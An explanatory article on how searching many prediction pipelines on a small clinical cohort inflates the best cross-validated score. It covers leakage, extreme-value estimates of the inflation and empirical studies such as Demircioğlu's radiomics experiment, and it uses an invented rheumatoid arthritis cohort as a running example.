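# Trying many prediction pipelines on one clinical cohort: how the best score becomes inflated, and how to correct and check it

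## What a pipeline search is and why its best score misleads

A clinical prediction model uses measurements a doctor can take today to estimate the probability of an outcome that isn't yet known, such as a tumour returning or a drug working. Researchers build these models from a cohort, a group of patients whose outcomes are already recorded. Cohorts are often small, especially where each measurement is expensive. *Just Add Data* (Tsamardinos, Charonyktakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in October 2021, 74.6% of the 4,348 curated datasets in Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive of molecular data, had 20 samples or fewer.

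Because computing costs little, a team with 100 patients can try thousands or millions of ways to build its model and keep the one with the best score. Part of any score is luck, because a different 100 patients would have produced a different number. The highest of many scores usually reflects good luck as well as a good model, so the chosen model tends to score lower on new patients. The average drop is called the optimistic bias.

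### From one cohort to 4.8 million configurations

In an invented cohort, 100 patients with rheumatoid arthritis start the same drug, and 50 of them respond within six months. The hospital has 200 measurements of each patient from before the first dose.

A pipeline is the whole chain of steps from these records to a prediction. Patient 17 has no reading for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, so the program fills the gap, perhaps with the cohort's average or the value from the most similar patient. It then puts the measurements on a common scale, because years of age and nanograms of protein are not directly comparable. A feature selector ranks the 200 measurements by how useful they seem for prediction and keeps the top 10 or 20. A classifier, such as logistic regression or a random forest (many decision trees that vote), learns from those and gives each patient a predicted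 chance of response. Classifiers have settings that the analyst must choose before training, such as the number of trees. Many classifiers also use random numbers, which depend on a starting value called the seed.

Each step offers a modest menu, and the menus multiply:

| Choice | Options | Configurations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Way to fill gaps | 5 | 5 |
| Scaling | 4 | 20 |
| Feature selector | 8 | 160 |
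| Number of features kept | 6 | 960 |
| Classifier | 10 | 9,600 |
| Settings for each classifier | 50 | 480,000 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 4,800,000 |

A configuration is one pipeline with all of these choices fixed. A search tries many configurations and picks one, the winning configuration, by its score. A program, a person or an AI agent can run the search, and an analyst who fits a dozen models over a month and remembers the best has run one too. Varying the random seed, the last row of the table, is the least defensible choice because ten seeds multiply the number of configurations by ten without adding any medical or statistical idea.

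Searches of this size are practical. Alcobaça and de Carvalho (2025), in *Exploring One Million Machine Learning Pipelines*, benchmarked combinations of preprocessing and classifier. Their later summary, *Automating Machine Learning Pipeline Design via Metalearning*, lists 13 preprocessing techniques, 16 classifiers and 211 datasets, so the million is a total across many datasets. Their follow-up, *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (2025), describes 500 × 10 sampled pipelines per dataset, with ten-fold cross-validation and limits of ten minutes per pipeline and 24 hours per dataset. Maia, de Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *PIPES*, combined 2 ways to handle missing values, 3 encodings of categories, 7 scalings, 14 feature steps and 16 classifiers in every possible way. They ran the resulting 9,408 pipelines on 300 datasets, with every setting at its default.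 Trying 50 combinations of settings per pipeline, with ten seeds for each, would have raised the count from 9,408 to 4.7 million.

Medical teams already work at such a scale on single cohorts. JADBio, the automated tool described in *Just Add Data*, trained 127,160 models from 3,179 configurations in 44 minutes on one Chinese cohort of colorectal cancer patients and healthy controls. That is about 48 models a second. At that rate, training five models for each of the 4.8 million configurations would take just under six days. MILO, another automated platform, produced more than 300,000 models for each of three sets of inputs in a COVID-19 study, *Comparing machine learning screening approaches using clinical data and cytokine profiles*. *Automated machine learning for endemic active tuberculosis prediction from multiplex serological data* presents the size of MILO's search as an advantage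 because the analyst doesn't have to rely on one algorithm. A wide search can find a better model, but the score reported for that model can mislead.

### How a configuration gets its score

A common score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder. For example, if a model gives two responders 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-responders 0.6 and 0.2, it orders three of the four possible pairs correctly and misorders only 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC needs no threshold for calling a patient a likely responder, which is why the table above has no row for thresholds. The arthritis cohort contains 2,500 pairs of responder and non-responder, but they come from only 100 people, so a few unusual patients can change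 the AUC.

A fair score needs patients who were not used to train the model, and cross-validation provides them from within the cohort. The program splits the 100 patients into five groups of 20, trains a model on four groups, predicts the outcomes of the fifth, and repeats this until every patient has a prediction from a model trained without them. As Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis explain in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (2018), this procedure evaluates the method of building a model, and the team then applies that method to all 100 patients to get the model it will use in place of the five trial models. Because each trial model was trained on only 80 patients, the score of a single configuration chosen in advance is, if anything, a little low on average.

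A held-out set is simpler. The team sets aside 30 patients before the search begins, searches on the other 70, and scores the finished model on the 30. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, describes a lymphoma study in which investigators compared several kinds of predictor on two-thirds of the samples and used the rest only after they had agreed on one fully specified model. With 100 patients, this approach has two serious drawbacks, because the model learns from fewer people and 30 people give an imprecise score. External validation uses patients from another place, time or study, so it also checks whether the model works in other settings.

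The names for these datasets vary between fields. In work on neural networks, a "validation set" usually means data that helped to choose the model, so it is part of the search. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve "test" for data that play no role in development.

### Memorising, leakage and the luck of the search

A score can be too high for three reasons. People often call all three "overfitting", but fixing one does not fix the others.

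Memorising the patients is the crudest way a model can earn a misleading score. *Analysis of Gene Expression Data Using BRB-Array Tools* points out that when measurements far outnumber patients, some combination of them will always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the measurements are random numbers. A model built on that combination fits those patients but has learned nothing about the disease. Simon reports a simulation of the extreme case, with 20 gene profiles of 6,000 genes each, all drawn from the same distribution. Ten were arbitrarily labelled class 1 and ten class 2, so no model could do better than chance on new samples. Yet models scored on the same 20 profiles they had learned from made no errors in 98.2% of the simulated datasets. Scoring models on patients they have not seen removes this problem.

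That cure fails when there is leakage, which means that information about the test patients reaches the building of the model by any route. Suppose the arthritis team ranks its 200 measurements on all 100 patients, keeps the best ten, and only then splits the patients into five groups. The choice of those ten measurements then depends partly on the patients who will be used for testing. In Simon's simulation, choosing genes on all 20 profiles before cross-validating still gave zero errors in 90.2% of datasets. Repeating the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation raised the median to 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing should give.

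Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways, such as when the program scales the data using the average and spread of the whole cohort before the split. Repeated records from the same person can cause leakage too. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of EEG, a recording of brain activity, from 30 people. For a model that will be used on new people, these are only 30 independent units, and a random split of the 600 segments puts segments from the same person in both the training and test sets.

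Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when no model has memorised its training data and no information has leaked. If two configurations both have a true AUC of 0.70, and each independently scores 0.65 or 0.75 with equal probability, each score is right on average. But the higher of the two is 0.75 three times out of four, so the winner's score averages 0.725. With ten such configurations, the winner scores 0.75 almost every time, although its true AUC is still 0.70. Real configurations resemble one another, so trying 4.8 million of them gives far fewer than 4.8 million independent chances of a lucky score, but the best score is still too high on average.

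Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, isolated this effect using simulated datasets of 40 samples, half in each class, with 6,000 random features unrelated to class. For a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, they tried a grid of values for two settings. They selected the three best features anew in each round of cross-validation, so the held-out samples did not influence the selection. The winning settings had a cross-validated error below 30% in 38% of the datasets, although their true error rate on new samples was 50%. With shrunken centroids, a classifier for which they tuned one setting, the same thing happened in 18.5% of the datasets. Both searches were small, since the rest of the pipeline was fixed.

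Choosing the configuration with the best score could also be called leakage, since the choice depends on scores from the test patients. Varma and Simon treat both problems as violations of one rule, that every step of training belongs inside the cross-validation loop. It is still useful to distinguish them. A leak can inflate the score of even a single configuration, and correcting the code removes it. Inflation from choosing the best score occurs even when the code is correct, and it tends to grow as the search widens.

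Choosing the pipeline with the best score does not always do harm beyond the inflated number. In *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026), the best and second-best configurations of each model differed by less than 0.0005 in AUC, while the winner's cross-validation standard deviation was about 0.012. Both configurations were tested on the same patients, so some of that variation cancels in the comparison, but the difference is so small that chance may well have decided the order. If the two are equally good, it doesn't matter which is chosen. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study a worse case, in which the search replaces an earlier leader with a configuration that scores better but performs worse on new data. They reanalysed published tuning runs, excluding those where tuning had brought almost no gain at any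 point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no such loss, while about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

### How the problem came to light

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis credit Jensen and Cohen with first reporting the problem in machine learning, under the name "multiple comparisons in induction" (induction means learning a rule from examples). In statistical testing, 20 tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level yield one false alarm on average. Jensen and Cohen argued in 2000 that a learning algorithm runs a similar risk whenever it scores many candidates and takes the maximum. They traced several known failings to this step, including the tendency of longer searches to end in worse models. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

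Medicine encountered this problem with the microarray, a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, when few studies had more than several dozen samples. In 2003 Simon complained that numerous articles in the most prominent journals made invalid claims because of improper cross-validation. One example was a breast cancer study that predicted which patients would stay free of disease for five years. The flawed analysis misclassified 12 of the 44 disease-free patients (27%), and the proper one misclassified 18 (41%). The investigators reported both figures, but the proper one appeared only in supplementary results on a website, and the flawed one got more attention. These early warnings were mostly about leakage from selecting genes on the full dataset. The 2006 simulations raised the same concern about choosing settings, and Varma and Simon proposed nested cross-validation,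 which repeats the whole search inside each training part, as the remedy.

### Is there any signal, and how good is the model?

After a search, a team needs to know whether the data contain any signal and how well the chosen model will perform on new patients. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

Suppose the arthritis search reports an AUC of 0.78 and the model's true AUC is 0.62. A permutation test shuffles the outcomes among the patients, repeats the search and records the scores that arise when there is nothing to find. It may well detect the model's signal, but a doctor who relied on 0.78 would still be badly misled. In a small cohort, an estimate can also be free of optimistic bias and yet be weak evidence of signal. In Simon's simulation, where the data were pure noise, the correctly cross-validated models made anywhere from 0 to 20 errors on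 20 profiles, so a perfect result occasionally occurred by chance.

*Just Add Data* compares a winning model's score with its performance on new patients in a colorectal cancer analysis. The model used a reduced set of gut microbes, and its cross-validated AUC was 0.862 before correction for the number of configurations tried and 0.845 after. On a separate German cohort, its AUC was 0.834. All three figures lie within the confidence interval, so this one case cannot prove the correction right. The German patients also differed from the original Chinese patients in ways other than being new, and a drop in external validation can come from those differences as well as from the search.

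## Working out how much inflation to expect

Before training any models, researchers can roughly estimate the inflation with a short calculation. The inputs are the number of patients with and without the outcome, the number of configurations, and a guess at how similar the configurations' predictions will be.

### Why the highest score is too high on average

Each configuration's score on a cohort is its true performance plus noise, m = μ + e. The true performance μ is the average score the configuration would get over many cohorts of the same size. The noise e comes from which patients happened to be drawn, and it averages zero over those cohorts.

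Suppose configuration B is truly the best. In any cohort, the highest score is at least as high as B's, because B's score is one of those compared. Over many cohorts, B's score averages B's true performance, so the highest score averages at least that much. Tsamardinos and colleagues prove this in one line with Jensen's inequality, by which the expected maximum of several noisy quantities is at least the maximum of their expectations. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, Van Hasselt (2013) shows that the bias is zero exactly when a truly best option scores highest every time.

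The drop on new patients can be larger than this gap, because the winning configuration may not be B. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measure two parts of the drop separately. Optimism is how far the winner's reported accuracy is above the true accuracy of the best set-up available, and regret is how far the winner's own true accuracy is below it. In one of their examples, eight set-ups of a language model answered the same 64 test questions. On average, optimism was 3.09 percentage points and regret was 0.44, so the expected drop was 3.53 points.

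If all N configurations are equally good, regret is zero. If the noise is also normal with standard deviation σ and independent across configurations, the average excess is σ × E(N), where E(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. E(N) is 1.54 for ten configurations, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million.

A spreadsheet can approximate E(N) with the value that a standard normal draw exceeds with probability 1/(2N). This gives 3.29 for N = 1,000 and 4.89 for N = 1,000,000, both slightly high. The approximation is a version of Blom's formula, which McLatchie and Vehtari use in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) to estimate how high the best of many models will score by chance. They checked their estimate on simulated datasets of 100 points in which no candidate model was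 better than the baseline. The average best score over 100 repetitions closely matched the estimate.

There is also a simple upper bound, σ√(2 ln N), which comes to 3.72σ for a thousand and 5.26σ for a million. To derive it, take any positive number s. The exponential of s times the largest noise term cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of s times each term, and for normal noise that sum averages N·exp(s²σ²/2). Jensen's inequality and a logarithm then give

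expected maximum ≤ (ln N)/s + sσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2 ln N)/σ. Nothing in the argument requires independence, as Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, points out, so the bound also holds for configurations with similar predictions.

The excess grows very slowly with N. Increasing N from a thousand configurations to a million multiplies the excess by only 1.5.

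### A cohort with nothing to find

To turn these multiples into AUC, a team needs σ. The AUC rests on a count of correctly ordered pairs, which statisticians call the Mann–Whitney U. If the predictions have nothing to do with the outcomes, every ordering of responders and non-responders is equally likely. The standard error of the AUC is then

σ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)),

with n₁ patients who have the outcome and n₂ who don't. *Computation of the distribution of model accuracy statistics in machine learning* derives the version for two groups of equal size. For the arthritis cohort, with 50 responders and 50 non-responders, σ is √(101/30,000), or 0.058.

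Adding σ × E(N) to 0.5 gives the average best AUC when no configuration can do better than guessing:

| Patients with and without the outcome | σ | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.092 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.041 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 200 and 200 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The size of the smaller group largely determines the noise. If only 10 of the 100 arthritis patients had responded, σ would be 0.097, slightly higher than for 40 patients split evenly. Adding more non-responders, however many, could not bring it below 0.091. A team planning a search should therefore consider the size of its smaller group before the total size of its cohort.

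Quadrupling both groups halves the excess. To halve it by searching less, a team would have to cut a million configurations to about 80.

The figures in the table are rough for two reasons, which bias them in opposite directions. First, the normal curve approximates very rare events poorly. With 20 patients in each group, there are about 138 billion possible orderings of the two groups, and only 2,714 give an AUC of 0.95 or more. That is one in 51 million, whereas the normal curve predicts one in 1.8 million. Using the exact counts lowers the average best AUC of a million scores from 0.95 to 0.91. With 50 patients in each group, the correction is only about 0.01. Viakhirev and colleagues found the same tendency when they replaced real accuracy scores with normally distributed ones. The normal model usually overestimated the optimism, especially with few test cases.

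The second reason is that the formula treats the predictions as fixed before anyone compares them with the outcomes. This is correct for a finished model scored on new patients, but in cross-validation each patient's outcome also helps train the models that predict other patients. This makes the errors correlated, which can make scores vary more than the formula predicts. The extra variation can be large. Simon's pure-noise simulation occasionally produced perfect results, which 20 independent coin tosses would match only about once in a million attempts.

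### Configurations share their luck

The table also assumes that each configuration's luck is independent of the others', but all the configurations are scored on the same patients. If the arthritis cohort happens to include responders whose blood markers make them unusually easy to recognise, nearly every sensible configuration will score well, and none will gain an advantage over the others.

The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that any two scores have the same correlation r. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the standard construction for such variables, which here gives

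e = σ × (√r × shared luck + √(1 − r) × own luck),

where both kinds of luck are standard normal. The shared part is the same for every configuration, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages zero over many cohorts. Only the own part inflates the winner's score on average, so the excess becomes σ√(1 − r) × E(N).

At r = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.45, so with 50 patients in each group, the best of a million configurations averages 0.63 instead of 0.78. This average is 0.70 at r = 0.5 and 0.56 at r = 0.95.

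A million configurations with a correlation of 0.8 produce about the same inflation as 40 independent ones, so the raw count overstates the effective size of a search. Training the same random forest with ten seeds gives ten similar rankings of the patients, and a small change to a setting may give almost the same ranking again. But the exact count matters much less than the correlation. Using one seed instead of ten in the arthritis search would cut it from 4.8 million configurations to 480,000 and, if the rest were independent, lower the expected best score only from 0.80 to 0.77.

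When there is no signal, r equals the rank correlation between two configurations' predictions across the patients, so a team that has saved its predictions can calculate it. No single value describes a whole search, because two seeds of one forest agree more closely than a forest and a logistic regression. But if the scores are normally distributed and equally noisy, a lower correlation always means a higher expected maximum. The lowest correlation between any two configurations, if it isn't negative, then gives a cautious estimate of the inflation.

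Negative correlations are possible but seem uncommon. Viakhirev and colleagues checked nine pools of candidate models and found a negatively correlated pair in only one, a set of 16 wine classifiers. They also compared testing eight candidates on the same 64 cases with giving each candidate its own eight. In a breast cancer dataset, sharing the cases inflated the best accuracy by 1.02 percentage points, while separate cases inflated it by 2.44. Across all their comparisons, separate cases produced a median of 4.9 times as much inflation, partly because each candidate had fewer cases. They scored finished models without retraining them, so their results don't include the extra noise from cross-validation.

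Shared luck averages out over many cohorts, but it still shifts the best score a team gets from its one cohort. In the example with r = 0.8, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.052. The best score averages 0.63 over many signal-free cohorts, but it would exceed 0.68 in about one in six of them. Subtracting the expected inflation from a winning score does not reduce this uncertainty.

### When some configurations really are better

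So far we have assumed that all configurations are equally good, which is when the best score is most inflated. If one is much better than the rest, it will score highest in nearly every cohort, so choosing the top score adds little inflation.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows how the bias shrinks as the options' true values move apart. A decision-maker picks the highest of three independent estimates, each with one unit of noise. If the three true values are equal, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 units on average. If they are one unit apart, the average excess is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the excess is 0.07. Because of a simulation error, the original article gave 0.22 for the one-unit gap, which made the bias appear to fade faster than it does.

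In the arthritis cohort, one unit of noise is about 0.058 of AUC. Three configurations with true AUCs of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.76 would be about one unit apart, and if the noise in their scores were independent, the winner's score would be about 0.03 too high. If the noise had a correlation of 0.8, the part specific to each configuration would be only 0.026. The gaps between configurations would then be more than twice that noise, and the winner's score would be less than 0.005 too high. Correlation reduces the inflation both by shrinking the noise that causes it and by making real differences easier to detect.

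McLatchie and Vehtari ran a similar test with more models. They simulated 100 data points and compared up to 100 models, only one of which used a predictor related to the outcome. With 100 models, the bias was large enough to matter until the correlation between that predictor and the outcome reached about 0.3. Many useful clinical measurements correlate more weakly than that with the outcomes they help predict.

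Tsamardinos and colleagues say the bias depends on the number of configurations, the correlation between their performances, the sample size, and the gap between the best configuration and the rest. A literature summary in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) adds the search strategy and the type of setting being tuned. Trying a million configurations can therefore inflate the best score seriously in one study and very little in another.

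### How noise leads a search to a worse model

Besides inflating the best score, noise in the scores can lead the search to choose a worse model than it otherwise would, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*.

One simulation used 1,000 datasets of 64 points each, generated from a known source so that every model's true error could be calculated. The classifier had a separate scaling setting for each input, and a program adjusted these settings step by step to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling for as long as the program ran, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the 64 points. The rise was modest on average but substantial in some datasets.

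Cawley and Talbot attributed the problem to the variance of the score. A score that is 0.03 too low for every configuration still ranks them correctly, but one that is correct on average and very noisy may not. In another experiment, they trained models on a fixed set of 256 points and chose the settings using 64 separate points, repeating this with 100 different draws of the 64. The chosen models ranged from far too simple to far too complicated. When they increased the 64 points to 256, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

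They then compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, several of them medical. The simple version had one scaling setting for all inputs, and the flexible version had a separate one for each input. The flexible version is identical to the simple one when all its scales are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one.

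The risk was clearest in the heart disease data, which had 170 training cases and 13 inputs. The simple version had two settings to tune and misclassified 16.7% of the test cases. The flexible version had 14 settings and misclassified 22.8%, even though its cross-validated error was lower, so choosing between them by that score would usually have meant picking the worse model. The flexible version did significantly better on only one dataset, a set of images with 1,300 training cases, where there was enough data to make the extra settings worthwhile and the error fell from 3.0% to 2.2%.

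Cawley and Talbot found that even the simple version's reported error was too low when they chose its two settings on the full dataset before cross-validating. The error was understated on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and most on breast cancer data.

### What a wider search gains

Trying several configurations can still bring real improvement. Suppose the configurations' true AUCs vary around their average with standard deviation τ, and each score also has its own chance error with standard deviation s = σ√(1 − r). If both are normal and independent, the best score will on average exceed the configurations' average true AUC by √(τ² + s²) × E(N). A fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that rise is real improvement, and the rest is luck.

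For example, suppose a thousand configurations have an average true AUC of 0.70, and the luck specific to each one has a standard deviation of 0.026. If their true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, the winner's reported AUC will be 0.83 on average and its true AUC 0.77. If that standard deviation is only 0.01, the averages are 0.79 and 0.71. The reported scores are similar, but the winner's true AUC is 0.07 above the average configuration's in the first case and only 0.01 above it in the second.

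The ratio also shows which additions are worth making. A new way of measuring inflammation, or a classifier that works on a different principle, may widen the real spread. Extra random seeds widen it very little, so most of what they add to the best score is luck. Viakhirev and colleagues tested a pool of eight seeds whose true accuracies differed by 1.1 percentage points between best and worst, but most of the best seed's apparent gain was still bias.

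Under these assumptions, adding configurations of the same quality never lowers the winner's true performance on average. The harm that Cawley and Talbot found requires a further condition, such as added configurations that are typically worse than the existing ones or have noisier scores. Very flexible models on small cohorts often have both problems. True performance also stops improving eventually, because no configuration can extract information that the measurements don't contain, while the expected luck in the best score keeps growing as more configurations are tried.

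Tuning often gains little. In 38.5% of the runs that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed, it improved test performance by less than 0.001 over the first or default configuration. Longer searches were more likely to discard a better earlier configuration, although this effect levelled off.

Schneider and colleagues also found that better scoring led to the selection of better configurations. They modelled searches of 500 configurations on datasets of 500 to 5,000 records. For a simple linear classifier tuned by AUC on 500 records, their estimates imply that the selected configuration fell 0.022 short of the best one tried when it was chosen using a single held-out fifth of the data. The shortfall was 0.017 with five-fold cross-validation and 0.015 when the cross-validation was done five times with different splits.

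A team with a fixed computing budget can score each configuration with five repeats if it tries a fifth as many. Cutting a million configurations to 200,000 lowers E(N) by only 7%. The repeats reduce the noise from how the program happened to split the patients, but not the noise from having only those patients.

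## How large the inflation has been when measured

The formulas above require guesses about how similar the configurations' predictions are and how much their true performance varies. Experiments can measure the inflation without these guesses. A researcher can run the search on some patients and score the winning model on the others, or run the search on data with no signal, where any score better than chance is luck.

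### Searching on half of each cohort

*Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2026) used the first approach on 32 public datasets. Radiomics turns a medical scan into a long list of numbers, called features, and uses them to predict, for example, whether a brain tumour carries a certain mutation. The datasets had 114 to 969 patients, with a median of about 200, and 105 to 11,165 features.

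Demircioğlu split each dataset randomly in half, ran the whole search on one half and scored the winning model once on the other, then repeated this with ten different splits. A typical search therefore used about 100 patients, like the arthritis cohort. The search covered three feature selectors, six numbers of features to keep and four classifiers, which makes 72 combinations before counting the classifiers' own settings. Feature selection took place inside the cross-validation, so leakage from that step cannot explain the results.

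With ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, the winning configuration's AUC averaged 0.763 in the search and 0.662 on the other half, so it lost almost two-fifths of its apparent advantage over guessing. The table shows the averages for several schemes. In each, Demircioğlu refitted the winning configuration on the whole searched half before testing it. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

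| Scheme | AUC estimated on the searched half | AUC on the other half | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.763 | 0.662 | 0.102 |
| Ten-fold, repeated five times | 0.744 | 0.668 | 0.076 |
| Five-fold, with 30% held out | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
| Nested, five outer parts | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 |
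| Nested, ten outer parts | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.005 |

Both halves came from a random split of the same cohort, so a change of hospital or scanner cannot explain the drop. Nested cross-validation gave nearly unbiased estimates on the same data. The inflation therefore came from reporting a score that had also helped to choose the winning pipeline.

As a rough check, the earlier formula gives an excess of 0.10 for about 15 equally good configurations with independent chance errors, assuming 50 patients in each group and no signal. Demircioğlu tried many more than 15 configurations, but much of their chance error was shared.

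Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times cut the inflation by a third, to 0.06, and raised the winning pipeline's true AUC slightly, from 0.662 to 0.669. This supports using computing time on repeats, although the remaining inflation is still large enough to mislead a doctor.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. The inflation under ten-fold cross-validation had a standard deviation of 0.063, so a single team's score could be inflated by almost nothing or by well over 0.15. Inflation also affects scores that need a threshold. Demircioğlu reran the search to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The coefficient averaged 0.456 in the ten-fold search and 0.250 on the other half.

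Demircioğlu highlights a larger AUC gap of 0.128, which comes from a variant that averages the predictions of the ten cross-validation models. This variant had the same search score of 0.763 but scored 0.635 on the other half, lower than the refitted model. The relevant gap for a team that refits its winning pipeline on the whole cohort is 0.102.

Inflation was smaller in datasets with more patients, but it was not significantly linked to the number of features or the ratio of features to patients. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the datasets also differ in disease, scanner and difficulty. Only a few datasets were large, and Demircioğlu calls the conclusion about sample size tentative.

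### Why an earlier study found nested cross-validation unnecessary

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) asked whether the extra computing that nested cross-validation requires leads a team to choose a better algorithm. Their conclusion seems to be the opposite of the earlier one, though Cawley knew of the danger, having helped to establish it in the 2010 work with Talbot.

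Wainer and Cawley split each of 115 datasets into halves six times. On one half they chose the best of 12 algorithms twice, once by the ordinary cross-validation score and once by the nested score. The two choices matched 62% of the time, against 8% for random choice. With only the three strongest algorithms, they matched 71% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Wainer and Cawley then measured the difference in accuracy between the nested choice and the ordinary choice on the other half. On average this difference was smaller than the error in the nested estimate, which they took as the smallest difference that mattered.

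They accept that the ordinary score is too high, but it can still rank the best algorithm first if the inflation is about equal for all of them. Demircioğlu agrees that ordinary cross-validation is a valid way to choose a configuration and objects only to reporting its score as an estimate of performance. The two papers therefore conflict much less than the title of the first suggests. In the radiomics experiment, the nested procedure ended with an ordinary cross-validation to choose the final model, so it produced equally good models and a less inflated estimate.

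Wainer and Cawley also found a sign that the inflation differed between algorithms. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, ranked first by the ordinary score but third by the nested one. It had three settings to tune, more than either of its closest rivals. They therefore warn researchers not to use the ordinary score to claim that one algorithm beats another, and they are less confident in their conclusion when some algorithms have far more settings than others. That warning applies to many pipeline searches, which tune several steps at once.

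Their data also show that trying several algorithms can be worthwhile. Always using random forests, the best algorithm on average, lowered accuracy by more than their threshold allowed.

Their datasets came from the UCI repository, a public collection widely used for testing algorithms. Demircioğlu reran the radiomics experiment on 110 of them to measure the inflation. Ordinary cross-validation inflated the AUC by only about 0.008, less than a tenth of the inflation in the refitted radiomic models.

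Several differences between the collections could explain this:

- **Signal.** The average AUC was about 0.89 on the UCI datasets and 0.66 on the radiomic ones. An AUC near 1 has less room to vary. With 50 patients in each group, Hanley and McNeil's standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.034 for an AUC of 0.89 and 0.054 for one of 0.66. A strong signal can also separate good configurations from bad ones, leaving less for luck to decide.
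- **Sample size.** Some UCI datasets had thousands of records, and Demircioğlu capped them at 5,000. The largest radiomic dataset had 969.
- **Dimension.** The UCI datasets have few features relative to their records, while most of the radiomic ones have more features than patients. Yet the number of features did not predict the inflation within the radiomic collection, so dimension may matter less than the contrast suggests.
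- **Size of the search.** The UCI runs had no feature selection, which removed 18 combinations of selector and number of features for every classifier setting. Part of the fall in inflation may simply reflect a smaller search.

The rerun changed all of these at once, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. Demircioğlu emphasises the weak signal in radiomics and cites simulations by Subramanian and Simon, who found inflation even with few features when the link between features and outcome was weak.

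A team can still use the two collections as reference points. The arthritis cohort, with 100 patients, 200 measurements and probably a modest signal, is much closer to the radiomic datasets. Inflation of 0.06 to 0.10 would be unsurprising after a search of a few hundred configurations, and a search of 4.8 million could produce more. A team with 2,000 patients and an AUC near 0.9 would more likely see inflation of about 0.01.

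### Shuffled outcomes in cancer data

The oldest large measurement of this kind dates from the microarray era. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) tested what happens when an analyst tries many reasonable methods and reports the best. They used two well-known datasets, one of 62 colon tissue samples and one of 102 prostate tissue samples, where the task is to tell tumours from normal tissue. They shuffled the labels 20 times, which keeps the real correlations among the genes. After each shuffle, they ran 124 variants of ten classification methods with five-fold cross-validation.

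The median error over all variants and shuffles was 43% for the colon data and 52% for the prostate data. Keeping only the best variant from each shuffle lowered the median error to 31% and 41%, although the shuffled data contained no real signal that could justify either improvement.

The colon dataset has 40 tumours and 22 normal samples, so a rule that calls every sample a tumour is wrong only 35% of the time. Luck lowered the error rate to 31%, about 4 percentage points better than that rule, which would look like a discovery only to a reader who assumed that guessing gives 50%. In the prostate data, where the groups are almost equal in size, luck gained 8 points over the same kind of rule.

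Most of the inflation came from switching between methods. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the gene selection method and the number of genes, only 16 variants remained, yet the best of them still had median errors of 34% and 46%. Most of the other 108 variants were small changes to the same methods, so chance affected their scores in much the same way. An analyst who tries ten different methods by hand can therefore produce much of the inflation that a far larger automated search would.

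Boulesteix and Strobl also ran the search with the true labels on random subsets of the samples. The best error rate stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate as the subsets shrank to 60% of the full cohort. Each method got worse with fewer samples, but its error estimate also became noisier, and taking the lowest of 124 noisier estimates offset the loss. A team that judged its data by the best error rate would not have noticed that it had too few patients.

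### Separating leakage from luck

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) tested models on purely random data, where the true accuracy of any model is 50%, and varied the sample size from 20 to 1,000. The procedure they call K-fold cross-validation gave accuracies well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples and still visible at 1,000. Accuracies from nested cross-validation and from a separate test set stayed close to 50% at every sample size.

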